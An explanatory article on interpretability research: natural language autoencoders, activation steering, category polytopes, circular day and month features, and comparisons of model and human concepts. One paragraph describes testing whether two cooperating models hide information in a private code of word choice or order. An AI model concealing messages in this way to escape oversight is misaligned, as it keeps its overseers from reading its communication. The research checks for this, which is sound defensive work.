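This test distinguishes trained dictionaries from random ones, which several standard tests did not do reliably. The zero for random directions was almost guaranteed, though, since even the closest match among several thousand random directions points a very different way. The pass rate of up to 70% for trained pairs is more informative, because for a pair to pass, two separate training runs must have arrived at latents with nearly the same effect. This result may not carry over to language models, and in the least favourable setting, 88% of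 the pairs failed.

### Text as the code

A dictionary can describe a vector only as a weighted list of entries, and someone still has to name each one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with text. Their autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* V receives an embedding vector h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* R receives only this description and produces a vector. Training reduces the usual reconstruction error:

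loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor learns from this error directly, but the verbalizer can't because its output is a choice of words, and the error does not vary smoothly with that choice. Instead, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and reinforcement learning makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words of a passage. This initial training gave an explained variance of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. Because of the initial training, the descriptions take some of their style,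 and perhaps some of their content, from Claude's guesses about what a language model represents.

The two models might also have learned a private code that carries information in the choice or order of words. The researchers tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The explained variance dropped only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

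### From rabbit to mouse

To test whether the descriptions match what the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the vector at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had started the second.

The researchers then edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the resulting vectors, Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text). Finally, they added this direction to the model's own vector at the line break, with a strength α:

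h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole vector with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers applied it at the layer in which earlier work had located the planned rhyme.

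A second experiment used an edit whose words had nothing to do with any particular answer, which avoids the objection that the first edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. The model had to name a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it usually named an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction to the vector at the end of the formula. The model then named odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector. However, its behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it with the public version.

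### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. The description for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges is not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims in such descriptions against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the topic. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed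 about the same throughout training, even as explained variance rose.

We can check claims about the text by reading it, but we can't check claims about what the model is computing that way. The verbalizer is also far more powerful than any probe. If the vector indicates only "Korean history", the verbalizer can add a likely king or chronicle from its own knowledge, and we can't tell from the description which details came from the vector and which were guessed. The rabbit and reward edits are therefore better evidence than the descriptions, because they change the original model's behaviour.

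Text autoencoders also provide little evidence about the linear representation hypothesis. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the verbalizer could decode information that the model stores along a curve or in some other non-linear form, so a correct description doesn't show whether the model stores the information linearly. Researchers have to examine the vectors themselves to find out what shape a feature has in the embedding space.

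## Regions, circles and other shapes in language models

Researchers can test the shape of a concept by moving the embedding vector and watching the output. The simplest such test is *steering*, which adds a multiple of one direction v to the vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A common way to compute v is to take a difference of averages, as was done for the smile vector, but using texts instead of faces. If the concept is a direction, increasing α should steadily change how strongly the output expresses the concept, and change nothing else. A straight path will eventually leave the concept if it is a bounded region or a curve.

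### Uneven results from straight-line steering

Even a perfect concept direction is useful for steering only within a limited range of strengths. Steering the last layer along a direction v with strength α adds α times v·u(y) to the score of the word with output vector u(y). Suppose v is a direction for praise, and the scores before steering are 3 for "the", 2 for "good" and 0 for "wonderful". The values of v·u(y) for these words are 0, 1 and 2.

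| α | Probability of "the" | "good" | "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 3 | 4% | 26% | 71% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

At α = 6 the model would write "wonderful" almost everywhere, including where the grammar requires "the". An edit to an earlier layer passes through non-linear steps, so its effect is harder to predict.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including Tan and colleagues (2024), as evidence that straight-line steering often makes text less fluent or less varied and has unstable side effects.

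Success also depends heavily on the concept and the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) derived a direction for each parent category, such as "part of France". They used the directions first to identify which parent an item belongs to, and then to steer the models. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the France direction from the vector for "Paris" at every layer, added the Germany direction, and counted the attempt as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table covers only items that all four models in the study had classified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

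| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B, reading | Llama 3.2 3B, steering | Qwen3 14B, reading | Qwen3 14B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organizations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the method changed Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer but failed to change LeBron James's from basketball to tennis. The most striking row is organisms for Qwen3 14B, where directions that identify the right parent 80% of the time change the answer only 12% of the time. The model may rely on another copy of the information, or the directions may detect something that only correlates with what the model uses.

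### Steering compared with prompting

We can also get a model to talk about a concept by asking it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting beat every steering method, and finetuning (further training of the model's weights) came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, and the difference of averages was among the best methods on that test.

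*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is a partial rebuttal. It found that sparse autoencoders come close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. This suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions that had been poorly labeled. It also means the method needs supervision, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to avoid.

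The finding that prompting outperforms steering is weak evidence against concept directions, because a prompt can affect many layers and word positions, each in a different way, while steering usually pushes in one fixed direction. The finding does undermine the stronger belief that finding a concept's direction gives full control over the concept.

### Categories as polytopes

Subtracting paired words such as "king" and "queen" gives a vector for gender, but "animal" has no opposite to subtract. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory behind the causal inner product to concepts without opposites. They require that adding the vector for "animal" makes animal words more probable without changing the relative odds of different kinds of animal.

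Adding v changes the log-odds of "cat" over "dog" by v·(u(cat) − u(dog)), so this requirement means that all animal words must have the same dot product with v. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero with v. We can then fix the length of v by requiring that v·u(y) equals ‖v‖² for every animal word. Here is a made-up example with three dimensions.

| Word | Output vector | Dot product with animal (1, 0, 0) | With mammal (1, 1, 0) | With bird (1, 0, 1) |
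|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| eagle | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| stone | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), and the step from "mammal" to "bird" is (0, −1, 1). Both steps are perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that both relations hold whenever vectors with these properties exist.

They represent a category with several members as a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Each corner is the vector of one member, and the polytope consists of all the points between the corners. Three members form a triangle, and four, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a tetrahedron.

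*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* tested the theory on 593 noun categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. It estimated each category's vector from some of the category's words and projected the rest onto it. After scaling, the theory predicts a value of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The unseen members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. This structure disappeared when the output vectors were shuffled among the words.

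### Nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the perpendicular steps and the polytopes would appear in almost any data. They ran the original code on five categories filled with about 100 unrelated objects each. These categories formed the same shapes and right angles. The animal categories also formed them when the researchers replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

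The right angles can come entirely from the word lists. Suppose six words have output vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular. We invent a category "blegg" that contains the first three, and a kind of blegg, "lant", that contains only the first. Under the length rule above, a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, so

blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

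The dot product of blegg with the step lant − blegg is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0. The words mean nothing here, and the right angle follows from one list being part of the other. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the members instead of the average in their version of this example. One of the relations they state then fails, but the average repairs it.)

A real vocabulary has too many tokens for all their vectors to be perpendicular. Gemma-2B, for example, has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. The causal inner product still brings most pairs close to a right angle, because it rescales the space so that the output vectors spread equally in every direction, and even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space this large. The polytopes are even less informative than the angles, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line.

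Golechha and colleagues also found that "joy" and "sadness" were perpendicular, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions. This is a weaker point, because joy and sadness are both emotions and occur in similar texts, so it isn't obvious what angle to expect.

Because of this objection, the perpendicularity and the polytopes are not evidence about what models learn. But the objection does not explain why unseen members of a real category project close to 1, or why shuffling destroys the pattern. Those findings support the more modest claim that words of the same category share a component in the output layer.

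### Regions with flat boundaries

Two proposals from 2026 define a concept as a region where several half-spaces overlap. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses one half-space per attribute. "Bird" might be the region where "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all exceed their thresholds. "Eagle" adds "can hunt", and each added condition can only shrink the region, so eagles lie inside birds. With strict thresholds, a penguin would fall outside "bird". Xiong therefore makes membership a matter of degree, so that an item with vector x has an attribute with probability

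σ(α(x·d − τ))

where d is the attribute's direction, τ its threshold and α the sharpness of the boundary.

Xiong proves that such regions form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them both (their meet) and a most specific concept above them both (their join). The proof works for any table of items and attributes, so random directions would produce a lattice too. A lattice is therefore evidence that embeddings encode concepts only if its attributes and ordering match the real ones.

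Xiong had another language model, GPT-4o, list attributes for WordNet items in five domains and label which items have them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions recovered these labels moderately well, with an F1 score (which balances missed attributes against false ones) of 82.5 for animals and 71.5 for events, while random directions scored under 50. The score for identifying which animal categories contain which others was 77.1, compared with 66.7 for a method based on average vectors.

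The meets are less convincing. The top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a kind of zebra. The operation seems to return neighbours of the two words instead of words for things that are both.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) takes the boundaries from the model's output layer. The model's most probable next word is the one with the highest score, u(y)·h + b(y), where b(y) is a constant for each word. Two words have equal scores along a flat boundary, so the points where "dog" scores highest form an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex. Ma and Wolfinger call this cell the concept "dog", and a category such as "pet" is the union of its members' cells. If the cell for "car" lay between those for "dog" and "cat", "pet" would not be convex, and no flat boundary could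 separate "pet" from "car".

These cells are exact, and they affect the output by definition. But the "dog" cell contains the vectors after which the model would write "dog" next, and even in a text about dogs, the next word is usually something else. Xiong's attributes are closer to what people mean by a concept, but Xiong only reads them from the vectors and doesn't change the vectors to test whether the model uses these attributes.

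*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits a region directly to a concept's examples, which neither of the earlier proposals does. The region is a cone around the examples' average direction, cut off at a minimum and a maximum length. Regions fitted to 50 examples contained, on average, 94% of 50 new ones.

But these regions also contain many non-examples. In a balanced set of examples and non-examples, only 50–55% of the points inside the region for a visual concept belonged to the concept, which is hardly better than chance. The figure was 79% for groups of related words in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 57% for broader meaning categories. The low figures are partly due to the fitting procedure, which widens the cone until it includes the most distant example. The photographs also usually show other things besides the labelled object. Even so, a region that contains nearly all the examples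 of a concept may be a poor guide to where the concept ends.

### Hierarchies across domains

Sakata and colleagues got their steering directions from linear maps that turn an item's middle-layer vector into its parent's. They trained a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy, such as from city to country. To test whether the maps apply beyond the training items, they held out some branches of the hierarchy. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa.

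The maps needed only about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose vectors have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. These dimensions differed between domains, so the hierarchies of places and organisms mostly occupy different subspaces, but the arrangement inside each subspace was highly similar. A model might therefore organize countries within continents much as it organizes species within larger groups, but in a mostly different subspace.

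This study goes further than the polytope study by covering names of several words and examining the middle layers, where most of the processing happens. The steering results also provide some evidence that models use these representations, although the results vary a lot between models. But 150 dimensions is far more than one direction per concept, and given the results for nonsense categories, any claim about similar shapes needs a comparison with made-up hierarchies.

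### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined the vectors that each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's vectors, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in other groups' vectors. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

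A feature that looks two-dimensional could be two separate one-dimensional features, so Engels and colleagues count a feature as two-dimensional only if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A circle meets this definition because its two coordinates constrain each other: on a circle of radius 1, a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have a second coordinate of 0. The researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on approximate versions of these criteria, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They found few other interpretable examples, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method failed to detect them.

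A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. Put Monday at 0 degrees and each following day 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further on. Saturday is then at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). "Two days after" is a rotation by 102.9 degrees, whose cosine is −0.223 and sine 0.975. Rotating a point (x, y) by an angle θ gives (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ), so the result is

first coordinate: (−0.223)(−0.223) − (−0.975)(0.975) = 1.00

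second coordinate: (−0.223)(0.975) + (−0.975)(−0.223) = 0

The point (1, 0) is Monday, which is two days after Saturday. If the days were numbered from 0 to 6 on a straight line, Saturday plus two would be 7, and the model would have to subtract 7 to get Monday.

### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", combining every starting day with every number of days from one to seven. They used a similar set of prompts for months.

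| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but scores about what guessing would, so having a circle does not imply being able to calculate with it.

In the two larger models, the researchers found the plane in which the starting day's vectors form a circle. They then replaced the point for Monday, for example, with the point for Thursday, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about Thursday. The intervention stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

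They also moved the point to positions that no real day occupies, at various angles and distances from the centre. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. In a separate test, "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday on the circle. These experiments are good evidence that the models use the circle to identify the starting day, which a probe could not establish.

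However, the models may not rotate the point. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B handles such questions by ordinary base-10 addition. The model was right every time when the sum stayed within the year, as in "three months after June" (6 + 3 = 9), but only 55% of the time when the sum passed 12, as in "three months after November". Rotation would make both kinds of question equally easy. "Two days after Saturday" also passes the end of the week, so the calculation above shows what the circle makes possible, but perhaps not what Llama does.

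The two sets of results don't fully agree. Engels and colleagues asked 144 month questions, 78 of which have answers in the following year, and Llama 3 8B got at most one of those 78 wrong. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used a later version of the model and also added more than twelve months, which may explain some of the difference.

### Steering along the curve

If days lie on a circle, a straight path between two of them passes through the inside, where no day lies. Halfway from Monday (1, 0) to Thursday (−0.90, 0.43) is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre. This point has a projection of only 0.20 onto the directions for Tuesday and Wednesday, compared with 1 for Tuesday onto its own direction, so it barely indicates any day.

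Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along straight paths with steering along paths that follow the curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer-28 vectors of all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. The probabilities for weekdays also form a loop, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days. Before steering the model, they checked whether distances between embedding vectors match distances along the output curve.

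| Concept | Correlation, straight-line distance | Correlation, distance along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 |

They then moved the vector from one answer to another in 50 small steps. Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the values in between, going from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. When the researchers instead searched for edits that kept the outputs natural, the resulting paths through the embedding space bent along the fitted curve.

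The shape of the path changes what the model does, which is strong evidence that the curve matters for behaviour. But following the curve is useful in fewer cases than the paper suggests. Both paths begin and end at the same points, so someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday gains nothing from the curve. The method also requires the researcher to supply a known arrangement of the concept's values, so it offers no obvious help when steering fails for a concept like "basketball player".

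### A circle in a flat plane

How much of the linear representation hypothesis survives depends on which version is meant. The circle lies in a flat plane, so we can write the weekday's part of the vector as a sum of two fixed directions,

cos θ · e₁ + sin θ · e₂

and a linear probe with two outputs can read the day from it. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense. They propose keeping the idea that an embedding vector is a sum of many sparse features, stored in nearly perpendicular subspaces, but allowing each feature to have several dimensions. Even the length of the vector has a meaning, because the radius of GPT-2's circles reflects how strongly the feature is present.

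The circle does contradict the strong form, in which each feature has its own line. On the e₁ axis alone, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62. There is also no single direction for "three days later". The step from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43), and adding it to Tuesday, (0.62, 0.78), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which points closer to Thursday than to Friday. Mistral's answers depend on the angle θ, which cos θ and sin θ determine together. Treating cos θ and sin θ as two features with a line each would satisfy the wording of the strong form, but neither is a property anyone would name.

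The circle is a milder exception than storage by magnitude in small recurrent networks, where swapping subspaces failed, because researchers can find the circle's plane with linear tools and replace its contents. A sparse autoencoder can also represent the circle with several latents that point to different parts of it, but someone who looks at one latent at a time will see "Monday" and "Tuesday" and miss the order of the days.

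The claim that a feature lies in a flat subspace rules out less as the subspace is allowed more dimensions. Any seven points lie in a flat subspace of at most six dimensions, so finding that the seven days of the week nearly fit into two is informative. The claim rules out much less for curves that bend through many dimensions, as the theory of word counts predicts for years.

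## Comparisons with human concepts and between networks

The directions and regions in a network's vector space may not match the categories people use. Psychologists have collected large sets of human ratings and groupings, which researchers can compare with a network's vectors. Comparing two networks is harder because their spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions.

### From small to large

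Dolphins and alligators are fairly similar in size but differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A single distance between two word vectors can't express both facts. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) therefore represented each property as a separate line in the vector space. For size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", averaged the nine differences, and projected each animal's vector onto the result.

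The method resembles the analogy tests on word vectors, but it produces a ranking that researchers can compare with people's ratings. It also avoids a weakness of probes, because researchers don't fit the line to those ratings, so any match between the ranking and the ratings can't come from training on them.

Grand and colleagues used 300-entry GloVe vectors in 52 tests, each on one category and one property, such as animals by size or cities by cost. About 25 people supplied the ratings for each test. The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47, and 25 tests had correlations above 0.5. The highest was 0.94, for first names by gender. The method failed for cities by cost (−0.15) and for professions by whether people work indoors or outdoors (−0.12). Disagreement among the raters explains little of this, because their ratings were very consistent in most tests.

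The subtraction was essential. When the researchers projected onto only one end of the scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how this can happen. Let "small" be (−0.2, 0.9), "large" (0.4, 0.9), "mouse" (−0.5, 0.8) and "elephant" (0.6, 0.1). The dot product with "large" is 0.52 for the mouse and 0.33 for the elephant, so the mouse ranks as bigger. Subtracting "small" from "large" gives (0.6, 0), which removes the component the adjectives share. The dot product with this difference is −0.30 for the mouse and 0.36 for the elephant, so the elephant now ranks as bigger.

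A few extreme items might have produced the good results, since "huge" probably occurs near "whale" and "tiny" near "mouse". Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 tests with clearly significant results, and the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. People's ratings of the remaining items were also less consistent, which could explain the drop.

### Odd one out

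Semantic projection tests properties that the researcher has chosen. In the odd-one-out task, a person or a model instead picks which of three objects is least like the other two, using any criterion. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such choices from each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. The 1,854 objects and the human choices came from earlier studies.

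The researchers then looked for a short list of non-negative numbers for each object that would predict the choices. Suppose the numbers stand for food, sea and red, with a lobster at (0.5, 0.6, 0.9), a strawberry at (0.5, 0, 0.9) and an oyster at (0.5, 0.6, 0). The dot product is 1.06 for lobster and strawberry, 0.61 for lobster and oyster, and 0.25 for strawberry and oyster. The lobster and the strawberry have the highest dot product, so the oyster is the odd one out. Without the entry for red, the lobster and the oyster would be the closest pair, and the strawberry would be the odd one out.

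| | People | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (chance is 33%) | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Highest possible score, given inconsistent choices | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Dimensions that match a human one | – | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |

The shared dimensions include animals, food and electronics. People also had dimensions for white, red and black. Neither model had these, although Gemini received pictures. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks. Du and colleagues compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. In one analysis, Gemini's dimensions matched the scans about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and ChatGPT's about 60% as well.

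Du and colleagues chose 66 dimensions to match an earlier study of people, so the number is not a finding. More importantly, the dimensions describe the models' answers, and their relation to the embedding vectors is uncertain. For two open models, the researchers compared the similarities implied by the answers with the cosines between internal vectors. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, whose vectors came from the part of the model that processes images.

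Measured similarities between concepts can also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that the similarities estimated from people's responses stayed much the same whether they listed features, rated pairs or compared three items. Those estimated from language models, including GPT-3, changed with the task. These models are now old, but newer ones need the same check before anyone treats dimensions from a single task as a model's general concepts.

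*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors from LLaMA3-70B, rather than the model's answers, to predict human odd-one-out choices. The predictions remained below the ceiling of about 68% set by disagreement between people. The missing colours also fit a wider pattern. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words and found that, in the words of their title, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

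### Robins and penguins

Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. A person and a network could agree on which animals are birds but disagree about which birds are typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of agreement in more than 40 models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments.

They first grouped the items' vectors automatically and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Vectors from the models' input layers averaged about 0.45, and those from the best layers about 0.55. BERT-large, which has only 340 million weights, reached 0.60. Word2vec and GloVe did about as well as much larger modern models.

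The typicality test correlated human ratings of typicality with the cosine between the vectors for an item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT's input vectors but below 0.15 for most models built to generate text. Layers that separated the categories best had even lower correlations.

That is good evidence that closeness to the category name doesn't track typicality, but weaker evidence that the models lack the information. Grand and colleagues found almost no correlation with human ratings when they used one end of a scale, and a moderate one when they used the difference between the two ends. Similarly, a direction from untypical to typical birds might track typicality even though the cosine with "bird" doesn't.

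Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of groups by

L = I(X; C) + β · D

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that a group label reveals about which item it is, and D is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their group. For eight items in two groups of four, the label halves the possibilities, so I is 1 bit. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. But the grouping algorithm chooses groups that make D small, while nobody fitted the human categories to these vectors. The human categories would probably score worse even if people and models organized concepts in much the same way.

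### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

Cooling a drink with ice is ordinary, cooling it with snow is unusual, cooling it with fire is impossible, and cooling it with yesterday makes no sense. According to *Shades of Zero* (2025), people can tell these four categories apart, although they give impossible and nonsensical events about the same likelihood, close to zero. Likelihood alone therefore can't capture all the differences.

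Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these distinctions in eleven language models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in category, such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) and inside a sigh (nonsensical). They subtracted one sentence's vector at the final full stop from the other's, then averaged the differences to get one *modal difference vector* for each pair of categories. To classify a new pair of sentences, they projected both onto the vector and compared the results.

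The new sentences came from other experiments. Some described biologically impossible events, whereas the original ones violated physics. Others were nonsensical because an object did something only a person can do, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". That sentence has the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop", so a list of the words is not enough to tell them apart.

In models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors classified the pairs at least as well as the sentences' probabilities did. They also beat random vectors and the main directions of variation in ordinary text. The vectors and the probabilities differed most clearly on sentences such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", which is more probable than it should be because "microscope" fits the topic. In these pairs the wrong sentence consistently had the higher probability, but the vectors usually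 gave the right answer. Brown University's April 2026 article *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* reports an accuracy of roughly 85% even for categories as close as improbable and impossible.

Models with fewer than 2 billion weights had worse and less consistent results on new kinds of sentences. Probability distinguished ordinary from nonsensical events better than their vectors did. The 2 billion threshold is approximate, and the gap may partly reflect age and training data, since four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, which is much older than the rest. Smaller models could separate nonsense from everything else on the original kind of sentence, though.

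The other distinctions appeared in a consistent order as models became larger. Models first separated ordinary from impossible events, then ordinary from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Lepori and colleagues found the same order from layer to layer and during one model's training. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

People often disagree about borderline cases, such as cleaning the floor with a hat. To see whether the vectors reflected this, the researchers projected each sentence onto three of the vectors and fitted a small statistical model that used the three resulting numbers to predict the share of people choosing each category. They left out each sentence in turn and predicted people's answers for it from the rest. The table gives examples for Gemma-2-9B in which people only had to say whether an event was possible.

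| "Someone is about to …" | People answering "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors also predicted which sentences people would disagree about better than the other methods did. This is a harder test than matching an expert's labels, because the averaging that produced the vectors used no information about disagreement. However, the final step used human answers to weight each projection, so the percentages don't come from the vectors alone.

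Projections onto the vector between ordinary and improbable events correlated well with people's ratings of how likely an event is. Projections onto the vector between impossible and nonsensical events correlated with how easy a sentence is to imagine. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may use imagination to tell impossible events from nonsensical ones, a hypothesis psychologists could test.

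The evidence that models *use* these vectors is preliminary. The researchers added them to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentences. With the vector for nonsense added, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "smile", as intended. But with the equivalent vector, Llama still completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "hammer", "bat" and "club". On average, the vectors for improbable, impossible and nonsensical made the completions progressively less probable, as expected. However, adding almost any large vector can make a model's text less probable, and the experiment did not compare these vectors with random ones.

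### The objection to shared spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that closeness between a network's activity patterns captures similarity of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that this can't explain how two minds share a concept. If my concept of a dog is a position in my space of activity patterns and yours is a position in your space, the positions are comparable only if the spaces are the same, which requires their dimensions to have the same meaning. Fodor and Lepore call the question of what makes two dimensions have the same meaning "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

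The objection applies fully to networks. Two training runs of the same network usually produce different axes, and two networks may have different numbers of units. In either case, the 40th entry of one network's vector does not correspond to the 40th entry of the other's.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accept that a point's meaning depends on its relations to other points, but argue that we can compare those relations without matching dimensions. They measure the distance between the points for each pair of inputs within each network, then correlate the two lists of distances. For m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 entries.

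| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Orange | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Blue | (3, 4) | (11, 10, −2) |

In this made-up example, the distances in network A are 1 between red and orange, 5 between red and blue, and 4.47 between orange and blue. In network B they are 3, 15 and 13.42. Each distance in B is exactly three times the one in A, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though the networks have different numbers of units and no axis of one corresponds to an axis of the other.

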